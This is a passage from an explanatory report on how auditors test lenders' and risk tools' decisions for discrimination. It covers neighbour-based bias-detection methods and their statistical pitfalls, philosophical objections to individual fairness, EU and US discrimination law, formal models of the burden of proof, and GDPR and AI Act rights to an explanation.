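If the auditor drops postcode as well, and the group makes up half of all applicants, the figure rises to 97%. But a file may contain a dozen weak proxies, and some of them may also be evidence of a person's ability to repay. An auditor who removes them all will be comparing applicants who have little in common.

The result also depends on who else is in the file. Zhao and Ng point out that a neighbour-based score can change with the reference population, even if the person's own prediction stays the same. In the example, the refusals would look consistent in a file that covered only the one district, but might not in a file that covered the whole city. An owner who controls the data can therefore influence the result.

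### A good reason that the file leaves out

The opposite error occurs when the lender had a legitimate reason that the auditor can't see. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. The auditor's file doesn't record missed payments. A refused woman's neighbourhood contains 50 women and 50 men who look alike on paper:

| | Women approved | Men approved |
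|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 30 of 30 | 45 of 45 |
| Missed payments | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

The auditor sees only the bottom row. The neighbourhood is large and evenly split, so if it also passes the objectivity test, ABIDE gives the claim "women are disadvantaged here" a strength of 0.3 under DF-QuAD. If the data included the missing column, the auditor would also see the two upper rows, where the gap is 0.

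IRB makes the same mistake. If a refused woman's five nearest neighbours are approved men who match her in everything else on file, IRB reports her sex as the reason, even if the real reason is not on file. Waller and colleagues prove that IRB finds the right attribute in this situation, but their proof covers only recorded attributes.

Lenders can always say that some unrecorded factor explains a gap, and an auditor can test how plausible that is. Suppose the lender ignores sex. It refuses a share *a* of the people without the factor and a share *b* of the people with it, and the factor is present in a share *w* of the women and *m* of the men. Then

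gap = (*b* − *a*)(*w* − *m*).

Since *b* − *a* cannot exceed 1, a yes-or-no factor can explain a gap of 0.3 only if it is at least 30 percentage points more common among the women. In the example, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have missed payments, which is just enough. The auditor can ask the lender for these two percentages. If they were 25% and 10%, missed payments could explain at most half of the gap.

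Adding a column can also hide a bias. If the lender gave men a week's grace before it recorded a missed payment and gave women none, a column of missed payments would make the gap disappear even though the lender had treated women worse. An auditor needs to know how the lender produced each entry before using it to explain a difference.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Imagine a lender that tosses a coin for every applicant. In a neighbourhood of 25 women and 25 men, each group's expected success rate is 50%, and the standard error of the gap between them (its typical size from chance alone) is

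√(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.14.

Suppose a coin toss decides each application in a neighbourhood of 25 women and 25 men. Ayoobi and colleagues used a minimum neighbourhood size of 30 in their experiments, so this one is large enough, and because it is evenly split, diversity doesn't count against it either. If their threshold of 0.01 applies to the gap in approval rates itself, the method will find bias whenever the women get at least one approval fewer than the men, which happens by chance 44% of the time.

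The auditor also cannot read the strength of the finding as a measure of confidence. DF-QuAD gives a strength of 0.2, equal to the gap in approval rates, whether the lender approved 10 of 25 women and 15 of 25 men or 1,000 of 2,500 women and 1,500 of 2,500 men. A lender that decided by coin toss would produce a gap at least that large against women about 10% of the time with the smaller groups, and practically never with the larger ones. The strength is therefore neither the probability that bias exists nor a significance level, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no bias.

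IRB has a similar problem. Suppose a lender applies a fair rule but mistakenly approves 2% of the people it should refuse. If a refused person has five neighbours who should also have been refused, the chance that at least one was approved by mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. In an audit of 1,000 such people, IRB would give a reason for roughly 96 of them, and each reason would be something that the wrongly approved neighbour happened not to share.

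### A thousand checks

These errors matter more when an auditor checks many people and treats the flags as evidence of a pattern. Suppose the coin-tossing lender has 1,000 applicants in 20 clusters, each with 25 women and 25 men. The people in each cluster are much more like one another than like anyone else, so everyone's neighbourhood is their own cluster. The auditor checks every woman for bias against women and every man for bias against men.

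With a threshold of 0.01 on the gap, the audit will flag about 444 people on average. A stricter auditor might require a gap of 0.28, about twice the standard error. A gap that large against a given group occurs by chance only 3.2% of the time, but 1,000 checks would still produce about 32 flags, all false.

The flags also come in batches. Everyone in a cluster shares the same neighbourhood, so a chance result in one cluster flags all 25 of its women. Even under the stricter rule, the audit will flag no women about 52% of the time and at least 25 women the other 48%. Those 25 women would have similar jobs and incomes, which could easily lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the lender penalises women like them, when all 25 flags come from the same chance result. Neighbourhoods in real data overlap less neatly, but the people in them still share much of the same evidence.

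If an auditor checks only women, every flag will concern a woman, so it helps to run the same check on men. In the COMPAS experiment, ABIDE flagged 77 African-Americans and one Caucasian. This contrast is better evidence than the 77 flags alone, but because the neighbourhoods overlap, those flags amount to far fewer than 77 separate findings.

The Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for running many checks, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of checks. For an overall error rate of 5% across 1,000 checks, a neighbourhood of 25 women and 25 men would be flagged only if their approval rates differed by at least 56 percentage points. The checks would often miss a lender that approved 75% of men and 25% of women.

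Testing the total number of flags makes more sense. The auditor can randomly shuffle the "woman" and "man" labels within each cluster and rerun the whole audit, repeating this a thousand times. If 300 of the shuffled files produce at least as many flagged women as the real one, the real number is unremarkable. As long as the distance measure leaves out sex, the neighbourhoods stay the same in every shuffle, so the test accounts for their overlap.

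### Equal decisions with unequal errors

IRB and ABIDE don't take into account whether a decision turned out to be right, so they can't address the main dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, defended the tool by arguing that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for both races.

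Suppose a neighbourhood contains 100 black and 100 white defendants with similar records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high-risk | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Later re-offended | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Re-offenders marked high-risk | 30 of 40 (75%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Others marked high-risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The black and white defendants re-offended equally often and got the favourable label equally often, so ABIDE finds no disadvantage. But black defendants who would not have re-offended were twice as likely as their white counterparts to be marked high-risk.

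An auditor who knows the outcomes could adapt ABIDE's graph by calculating both success rates only among the people who did not re-offend. The rates would be 40/60 for black defendants and 50/60 for white defendants, and the strength of "disadvantaged" under DF-QuAD would be 0.17. Auditing a lender this way would require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

ABIDE can also report a gap when the error rates are equal. Suppose a tool marks 80% of re-offenders and 20% of everyone else as high-risk, whatever their race. If 60 of 100 people in one group re-offend and 40 of 100 in another, the tool marks 56 people in the first group and 44 in the second. ABIDE would give "disadvantaged" a strength of 0.12 for the first group.

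A high-risk mark is also right more often in the first group, at 86% (48 of 56) against 73% (32 of 44). This would count as unequal treatment by Northpointe's standard. The three quantities are tied together by the formula

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*,

where *F* is the share of non-re-offenders marked high-risk, *p* the share of the group that re-offends, *v* the share of high-risk marks that prove right, and *t* the share of re-offenders marked high-risk. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but a different *p*, then *F* must differ too, unless every high-risk mark is right. Fleisher counts such conflicts among the main problems of group fairness, and cites proofs that many of its most promising criteria cannot hold together.

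*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues for keeping measures that conflict and documenting how far they disagree. An auditor following this approach would report ABIDE's gap next to the error rates, where these exist, and state which value each measure serves.

### Bias against combinations

A check on one attribute at a time can miss a bias entirely. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves them at these rates:

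| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| White | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The lender approves women and men at the same rate, and black and white applicants at the same rate, but it approves 40% of black women and 67% of everyone else. ABIDE can find this gap of 0.27 if the auditor names black women as the group, as in the experiments. The lender also approves only 40% of white men, which lowers the average for everyone else and makes the gap smaller.

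One remedy is to check every combination of attributes, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) divided the Adult data by sex and race into ten groups, which makes 45 pairs to compare. Adding four age bands would make 40 groups and 780 pairs. Many groups would also be tiny. Among the complete records in Adult, only 45 people of "other" race earn over $50,000, so any rate for the women among them is based on very few people.

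An auditor who has tested all the combinations still has to summarise the results, and the choice of summary can change the verdict. Suppose one lender approves four equally qualified groups at rates of 10%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and another at 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%. Both have a largest gap of 80 points. If the auditor counts how many of the six pairs differ by more than 10 points, the first lender looks fairer, with three pairs against six. If the auditor writes the gaps as fractions, squares them and adds them up, the second looks fairer, with 1.36 against 1.92, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

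Monnier and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They trained seven ordinary models on the Adult dataset and ranked them by several such summaries. Each model was the fairest on at least one summary. One model ranked first by its largest gap and last by the number of gaps above a set size. An auditor should therefore choose the summary before seeing the results, and publish it with the rates for each group.

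### Fleisher's four objections

The failures so far concern particular files and settings. Fleisher objects to the underlying idea that fairness consists in treating similar people similarly.

Fleisher's first objection is that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness. Fleisher imagines a college that rejects everyone, and a risk tool whose makers raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar defendants still get similar scores, but all of them can complain. One reply is that such treatment is unjust or harmful but not *unfair*. Fleisher disagrees, arguing that a rejected applicant could correctly call the treatment unfair.

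The second objection is about where the similarity measure comes from. Some researchers ask people to judge which individuals are alike and train a program on their answers. Averaging many answers cancels out random mistakes, but not a prejudice that the judges share. If every judge treats a woman's ten years of experience as worth nine of a man's, the average will too, however many judges there are. Fleisher suggests adding group comparisons, which can show a bias that emerges only in the aggregate. A plain Hamming distance isn't learned from human judges, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But it counts a difference in race as equal to a difference in education, which is also a judgement, and nobody has defended it.

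The third objection seems the most important for an auditor. Fleisher compares two universities. One has learned from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do better there partly because black students face racism. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can define similarity so that it counts as treating similar applicants similarly. Anyone who accepts only the second definition must already have a view about what is fair, so similar treatment cannot *define* fairness.

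Defenders can reply that a distance measure is still useful for collecting such views and applying them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, as long as nobody presents the result as a definition. It also suggests that an auditor who used raw scores should say so in the report, because a different choice could reverse the finding.

The fourth objection is that some values can't be put on a single scale. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide. Let *d* be each candidate's distance from an ideal applicant. If being undecided means the candidates are equally distant, then *d*(Claire) = *d*(Bridget) = *d*(Claire + 20). But Claire is a better candidate with the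 extra points, so *d*(Claire + 20) < *d*(Claire). No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions.

IRB and ABIDE will produce a list of nearest neighbours for Bridget whether or not the comparison makes sense. Fleisher considers replacing the distance with a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, but notes that this would give weaker constraints. The a fortiori rule for precedents also leaves some pairs uncompared.

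Fleisher still counts different treatment of similar people as evidence of unfairness, and wants auditors to use it together with group measures. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, likewise argues that individual and group fairness are not fundamentally opposed. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, defend a narrower role for individual fairness. They argue that it should rest on comparisons, that finite evidence should be enough to show any failure, and that the comparison should show who was treated worse. ABIDE's counts and IRB's approved neighbours are evidence of roughly this kind. This version of individual fairness is easier to defend partly because it covers less. For example, a lender that refuses everyone leaves no such evidence.

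### Räz on the choice of features

Individual fairness requires that decisions about two people differ no more than the people do. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that a sufficiently detailed description of people can make this requirement hold for every possible system. Suppose the file contains something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, the distance between any two different people is 1, and the distance between two decisions is at most 1. Then even a system that refuses all women meets the requirement. At the other extreme, if the file records nothing that distinguishes people, everyone must get the same decision.

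The argument doesn't carry over directly to IRB and ABIDE, because they look for the nearest people however far away those are. A unique file number adds 1 to every Hamming distance, which leaves the neighbours unchanged but still affects IRB's answer. Suppose the file records only race and a file number, and the lender refused a black applicant and approved all five neighbours, four white and one black. Without the file number, (race, Black) has a weight of 0.56 and IRB reports race. With it, race has a weight of 0.38 and the file number 0.35, so IRB reports the file number as the reason for the refusal.

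In every graph that contains attacks, the person's file number has the lowest weight of all their values, or ties for it. All the neighbours have a different file number from the person, so any pair that attacks one of the person's other values attacks the file number at least as strongly. An auditor would delete the file number column, but an exact job title or a street name can distort the result in the same way, and it is much less obvious that these should be deleted.

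Räz also shows that a system can satisfy individual fairness even after its owner alters the scores to hurt one group. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.4. In group A, 40 of 100 people score between 0.4 and 0.5 and 30 score higher. In group B, 10 of 100 score between 0.4 and 0.5 and 60 score higher. The lender approves 70 people from each group. It then lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and reduces all higher scores by 0.1. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so the new scores are still individually fair if the old ones were. But the lender now approves 30 people from group A and 60 from group B.

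One reply is that individual fairness was always meant to make people choose the relevant features openly, so an absurd choice is the chooser's fault. Räz sees some merit in this, but asks why a distance measure should be used to make that choice explicit. Räz recommends considering the size and detail of the feature set, requiring a system to preserve the order of candidates where order matters, and combining individual with group measures. A group measure would expose the altered scores, since approval rates now differ by 30 percentage points between the groups. ABIDE could also find that gap, provided its neighbourhoods contained people from both groups.

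## When does a difference in treatment count as unlawful or unjustified?

A gap of 30 percentage points between two groups' approval rates does not show that a lender broke the law. A claimant can use the gap as a premise in a discrimination claim, but must also show that a law covers the decision and the protected attribute, and that the two are linked. Even then, the lender may have a justification that the law accepts.

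A discrimination claim can fail before the statistical evidence is considered if the law does not cover the situation. European Union law prohibits sex and race discrimination in access to goods and services, including loans. Its directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment, so a borrower refused a loan because of age has to rely on national law.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

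Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. For example, the Finnish credit score gave men fewer points than women. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage and the rule has no adequate justification. A minimum income for borrowers could be indirect discrimination if fewer women than men meet it.

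Claimants in ordinary civil cases must prove the facts they allege, but in discrimination cases the defendant usually holds the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice therefore began to adjust the burden of proof in the late 1980s, and the equality directives now require courts to divide it between the parties. Ringelheim (2019) describes a two-stage test in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*. The claimant first establishes a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was no discrimination.

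The first stage does not require much certainty. Ireland's Labour Court held in 2008 that discrimination need not be the most likely explanation of the facts, as long as a court could reasonably infer it. However, courts in Ireland and Belgium require evidence that connects the lender's refusal to the claimant's sex, in addition to proof that she is a woman and that the lender refused her.

A common way to make the connection is to find a comparator, someone without the protected attribute who was in a similar situation and fared better. In *Brunnhofer* (2001), the Court of Justice accepted that a woman has a prima facie case if she earns less than a male colleague for equal work. IRB's approved neighbours are potential comparators. A court would still ask whether their situations were comparable to the applicant's, and a Hamming distance cannot establish that.

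Statistics can also support a claim of direct discrimination. French courts, for example, have considered figures showing that an employer hired few or no workers of the claimant's origin. ABIDE's success rates among similar people are evidence of the same type. In *Enderby* (1993), the Court of Justice told national courts to check whether the statistics cover enough people and whether they reflect chance or a short-term effect. ABIDE's size objection partly covers the first check, but nothing in its graph covers the second.

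A rule based on a proxy can lead to a presumption of direct discrimination if other evidence also suggests discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six to seven metres above the ground for everyone in a mainly Roma district, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court said that the national court could consider where the company used the practice, what it had said about Roma people, and its failure to produce evidence of the meter tampering it alleged.

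Indirect discrimination usually requires a different comparison. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least €30,000. It treats men and women with the same income identically, so IRB and ABIDE will find little or no bias if they choose neighbours by income. The disadvantage appears only in the wider pool of applicants, where fewer women reach the threshold. An auditor who reports only the local result could therefore clear a rule that a court would want to examine.

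The claimant doesn't always need statistics. Ireland's Labour Court has found it obvious that a requirement to work full time disadvantages women, and that a requirement to speak English disadvantages people with another native language. Ireland's Supreme Court took a stricter view in a 2015 case about school admissions, but Ringelheim considers that ruling inconsistent with EU law.

Once there is a presumption of discrimination, the defendant can dispute the facts behind it or offer a justification. For indirect discrimination, the defendant must prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. Few justifications are available for direct discrimination, especially on grounds of sex or race. Beale, in a paper for judges and lawyers, explains that the party asserting a justification should have to prove it because the claimant would otherwise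 have to refute a defence while knowing little about the defendant's business.

In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, a pay system was so opaque that a woman could not tell why she earned less than a man in the same job. The Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate (Stacey, 2014). A claimant could argue by analogy that a company using a model outsiders cannot understand, such as a lender's scoring model, should have to prove that the model does not discriminate.

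### Treatment and impact in the United States

American law draws a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment requires intent to treat people differently because of a protected attribute, whereas European law does not require intent for direct discrimination. Disparate impact is the unjustified effect of a neutral practice. The main difference from European law is which party has to prove what.

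| | Claimant's first step | Defendant's answer | Claimant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, direct discrimination | Show worse treatment and a likely link to a protected attribute | Prove that the attribute was not the reason, or that a permitted exception applies | None required |
| EU, indirect discrimination | Show that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Prove that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim | None required |
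| US, disparate treatment | Show facts that suggest intentional discrimination | Produce evidence of a lawful reason | Prove that the stated reason is a pretext |
| US, disparate impact | Prove that a specific practice has a disproportionate effect | Prove business necessity | Prove that a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose |

The steps for disparate treatment come from the Supreme Court's ruling in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), and courts use them when there is no direct evidence of intent. The defendant only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason, and does not have to convince the court that it was the real one. Congress wrote the steps for disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Under that law, the claimant must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative.

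Whether disparate impact applies to lending depends on the statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other attributes. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the regulation that implements the Act had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. A year later, the CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, issued a final rule that deleted the effects test. The agency reasons that "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG (2026).

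The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Courts may disagree with the agencies' reading of the law. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued to overturn parts of the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

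The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state law. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. The same gap in approval rates can therefore support a claim against a mortgage lender, or against a car-loan company in one of those states, even though the federal credit regulator does not treat it as a violation.

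### One claim as a graph

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the lender with the €30,000 threshold. A claimant's expert proposes a different rule that limits monthly repayments to 15% of income. More women pass it because they tend to ask for smaller loans.

| Rule | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least €30,000 | 450 | 700 | 25 points | 46 of 1,150 (4%) |
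| Repayments of at most 15% of income | 540 | 610 | 7 points | 46 of 1,150 (4%), estimated |

The dispute has three arguments:

- *D*: The income rule puts women at a disadvantage, so it is discriminatory.
- *N*: The rule is necessary to limit defaults.
- *A*: The repayment rule limits defaults equally well and has a smaller gap.

```
D ←── N ←── A
```

Without *A*, nothing attacks *N*, so *N* is accepted and *D* is rejected under the grounded extension. The lender wins, even though nobody disputes the 25-point gap. When the claimant adds *A*, it attacks *N*, because a rule is hardly necessary if another one does the same job with less harm. The grounded extension then consists of *A* and *D*, and the lender loses, although the approval rates under the income rule are the same in both cases.

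An ABIDE graph does not represent *N* or *A*, so it covers only part of the claimant's first step. To go further, an auditor would need to know the lender's aim and have a second rule to compare with the first.

### When the evidence is evenly balanced

The lender can reply to *A* with the argument *U*, that the repayment rule is riskier. The repayment rule would approve at least 90 women whom the income rule refuses, and nobody has seen whether they would repay. If they defaulted at a rate of 10% instead of the estimated 4%, total defaults would rise from 46 to about 51, or 4.5% of borrowers. *A* and *U* contradict each other, and suppose that the evidence for each is equally good.

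```
D ←── N ←── A ←──→ U
```

The grounded extension is now empty, and all four arguments are undecided. A court must still decide the case, so the burden of proof determines the result.

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens that lawyers often confuse. A party with the burden of production must offer enough evidence to put an issue before the court. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the court by the end of the case, or it loses on that issue. The law assigns these two burdens. The tactical burden depends on the state of the argument. It falls on whichever party would probably lose if no more evidence were offered, so it can shift back and forth many times.

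The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is balanced. In one of Prakken and Sartor's examples, a woman says she was insane when she accepted a contract. She has to prove it, so if the evidence is balanced, the contract stands. In another, a defendant accused of murder pleads self-defence. The defence must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution has to disprove it, so balanced evidence leads to an acquittal.

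In this model, a party meets the burden of persuasion if it has a *justified* argument at the final stage, meaning one that survives every attack. An argument in an unresolved conflict is only *defensible*, which is not enough. The standard of proof determines how much stronger one argument must be to defeat its rival outright. A slight advantage is enough on the balance of probabilities, but in a criminal case the advantage must leave no reasonable doubt.

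Discrimination claims split the burden of proof between the parties. This causes a problem for simple argument games, in which one player must remove all doubt about every point while the other only has to raise doubt. Prakken therefore changed the rules so that a player's role can vary from one proposition to the next. In a claim against a lender, for example, the claimant can have the harder task on whether women are at a disadvantage, and the lender on whether its rule is necessary.

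Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, build the burden into the calculation. Their method labels each argument accepted, rejected or undecided:

1. An argument is accepted if every argument that defeats it is rejected.
2. An argument without a burden is rejected if an accepted argument defeats it.
3. An argument with a burden is rejected if an accepted *or undecided* argument defeats it.
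4. If two arguments contradict each other and neither is stronger, the one with the burden does not defeat the other.

The lender's case comes out differently depending on who has to prove the point about the alternative:

| Argument | No burdens | The lender must prove necessity | The claimant must also prove the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U*: the repayment rule is riskier | Undecided | Undecided | Accepted |
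| *A*: the repayment rule works equally well | Undecided | Undecided | Rejected |
| *N*: the income rule is necessary | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |
| *D*: the income rule is discriminatory | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

In the third column, *N* has a burden and the undecided *A* defeats it, so *N* is rejected and *D* is accepted. This is roughly the European position on indirect discrimination, where the defendant must prove that its rule is necessary. In the last column, *A* also has a burden and no longer defeats *U*, so *U* is accepted, *A* is rejected, and the lender's defence succeeds. This corresponds to the last step of an American disparate-impact claim. The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite verdicts under the two systems.

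In the third column, the lender loses even though nobody knows whether the repayment rule is riskier. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) discusses a similar case, in which a doctor can't prove that she followed medical guidelines. One version of the paper's method finds her negligent but does not decide whether she followed the guidelines. The other also concludes that she did not follow them. The first version is safer for an audit, because the second would report that the repayment rule is equally accurate, and the lender might then adopt the rule without further testing.

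Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor's *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation* offers a framework that can place burdens of persuasion on any set of arguments in a Dung-style argument graph. An auditor could use it without first writing out the rules inside each argument.

### ABIDE's presumption of no bias

ABIDE gives the claim of bias a base score of 0. This suits the first stage of a European case, when the claimant bears the burden of proof, but ABIDE never shifts that burden to the lender afterwards.

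Suppose an auditor adds necessity to an ABIDE-style graph as an attacker of the bias claim, with a score of 0.5 to show that the evidence for it is evenly balanced. The gap of 0.25 is the only supporter. Under DF-QuAD,

*x* = (1 − 0.5) − (1 − 0.25) = −0.25,

so the claim's strength is 0 and the lender wins. A European court that found the evidence on necessity balanced would decide for the claimant.

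With one attacker and one supporter, the finding's strength is the gap minus the necessity score, or 0 if that is negative, so the finding survives only if the gap is larger. This makes little sense in law, because the size of a disadvantage and the quality of the evidence for a justification are different things. A lender with a 25-point gap could defeat the finding with only weak evidence of necessity, while one with a 60-point gap would need much stronger evidence.

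An auditor could imitate the legal shift by giving the claim a base score of 1 once there is a prima facie case, and letting only the justification attack it. The claim's strength would then be 0.5. The auditor would still have to add a rule that the claimant wins ties, as the burden of persuasion ensures in the labelled graphs.

### A formal model of a discrimination claim

*Burden of Persuasion in Meta-Argumentation* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to European discrimination law. In its example, an employer has repeatedly promoted men ahead of a woman, and men hold all the managerial positions. The model contains an argument that she suffered discrimination and an argument that she did not. The two arguments attack each other, and neither is stronger.

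Under another rule in the model, signs of discrimination put the burden on "no discrimination". Because the burden is the conclusion of an argument, the employer can avoid it by defeating the claim that there were such signs. This matches the defendant's first option in court, attacking the facts behind the presumption.

The program then checks three possibilities: "no discrimination" has no burden, has a burden and meets it, or has a burden and fails to meet it. The first conflicts with the accepted argument that a burden exists. The second requires "no discrimination" to be accepted, but its status is undecided. Only the third is consistent, so the program removes "no discrimination" from the graph and accepts the woman's claim.

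In the example's story, the fact that the company has many equally qualified women is evidence for the claimant, but the formal rules use it as the reason for "no discrimination", where the employer's own evidence presumably belongs. The error doesn't affect how the burden works, but it shows that a calculation can be valid even when a fact was translated badly into the formal rules.

### Searching a file for claims and defences

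The models of burdens apply to arguments that someone has already supplied. *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) describes an earlier system, LP2DD, that searches past decisions for evidence of discrimination. It extracts rules of the form "applicants with these attributes are refused" and reasons about them using legal concepts, including arguments that a defendant might use.

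The main measure is the extended lift, or *elift*. It divides the refusal rate of a protected group in some context by the refusal rate of everyone in that context:

elift = refusal rate for (group and context) / refusal rate for (context).

The user chooses a threshold *α*, and the system flags any rule whose elift is at least *α*. Lecture slides from MPI-SWS, a German research institute, give an example from a well-known German credit dataset. Among applicants who wanted a loan for a used car, the refusal rate was 17%. Among the women in that group who were over 52 and were or had been married, it was 100%. The elift is 6.06, above the chosen threshold of 3.

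The system then looks for a defence, which is a legitimate requirement that has the same effect as the suspect rule. For instance, if nearly all these women had unstable incomes, and the lender refused other used-car buyers with unstable incomes about as often, a requirement for stable income would explain the refusals. A suspect rule with no such explanation remains evidence of discrimination.

This covers more of a legal claim than IRB or ABIDE does, because it tests a possible justification against the data. But the user must decide which requirements are legitimate, and they must appear in the file. The search also can't show that a requirement is *necessary*. For that, someone would have to propose an alternative, as the claimant did with the repayment rule.

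### Using protected attributes lawfully

A lender that discovers a gap may want to correct it. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues, Lee and Cocarascu, 2024) reviews techniques for reducing bias in classifiers and discusses whether they are lawful. Some of these techniques raise a legal difficulty because they use the protected attribute to make the decision.

Suppose the lender lowers its income threshold to €26,000 for women and keeps it at €30,000 for men. The gap shrinks, but a man who earns €28,000 is now refused a loan that a woman with the same income would get. He has a strong claim of direct discrimination. More accurate statistics are unlikely to help the lender, because the Court of Justice's 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate data.

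The repayment rule is easier to defend because the lender uses data about sex to choose between the two rules, but then applies the chosen rule to everyone in the same way. Even this use of data about sex is controversial in the United States. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued over New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

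An audit also needs data on protected attributes, even if the lender's model doesn't use them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations generally need a specific legal ground to process special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not in these categories, so an auditor can more easily test for sex bias than for ethnic bias.

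The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act created a limited exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the special-category data, and delete it afterwards. They also could not pass it to other parties, which complicates outside audits. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the legal basis for bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

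### Rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is a decision that is necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

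The word "solely" once seemed to exclude many credit decisions, because a member of staff often makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The Finnish lender had relied heavily on an outside score.

Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may satisfy the requirement.

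IRB's output would not meet this duty, because it describes a pattern in the decisions and not the lender's procedure. A refused applicant could still use the output as a reason to ask for the lender's explanation, or as evidence in a claim.

The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The main duties for such systems, including those on data quality and human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the omnibus postponed these duties, which are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, until 2 December 2027. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

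Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't depend on the decision being fully automated.

Article 86's date of application is less clear than those of the other duties. The article is outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in those sections, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, a refused borrower can rely more safely on the GDPR. That may change too, because a separate omnibus would amend the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported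 in July that governments had delayed their vote on this omnibus because they disagreed about its content.

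## How can people question a finding and act on it?

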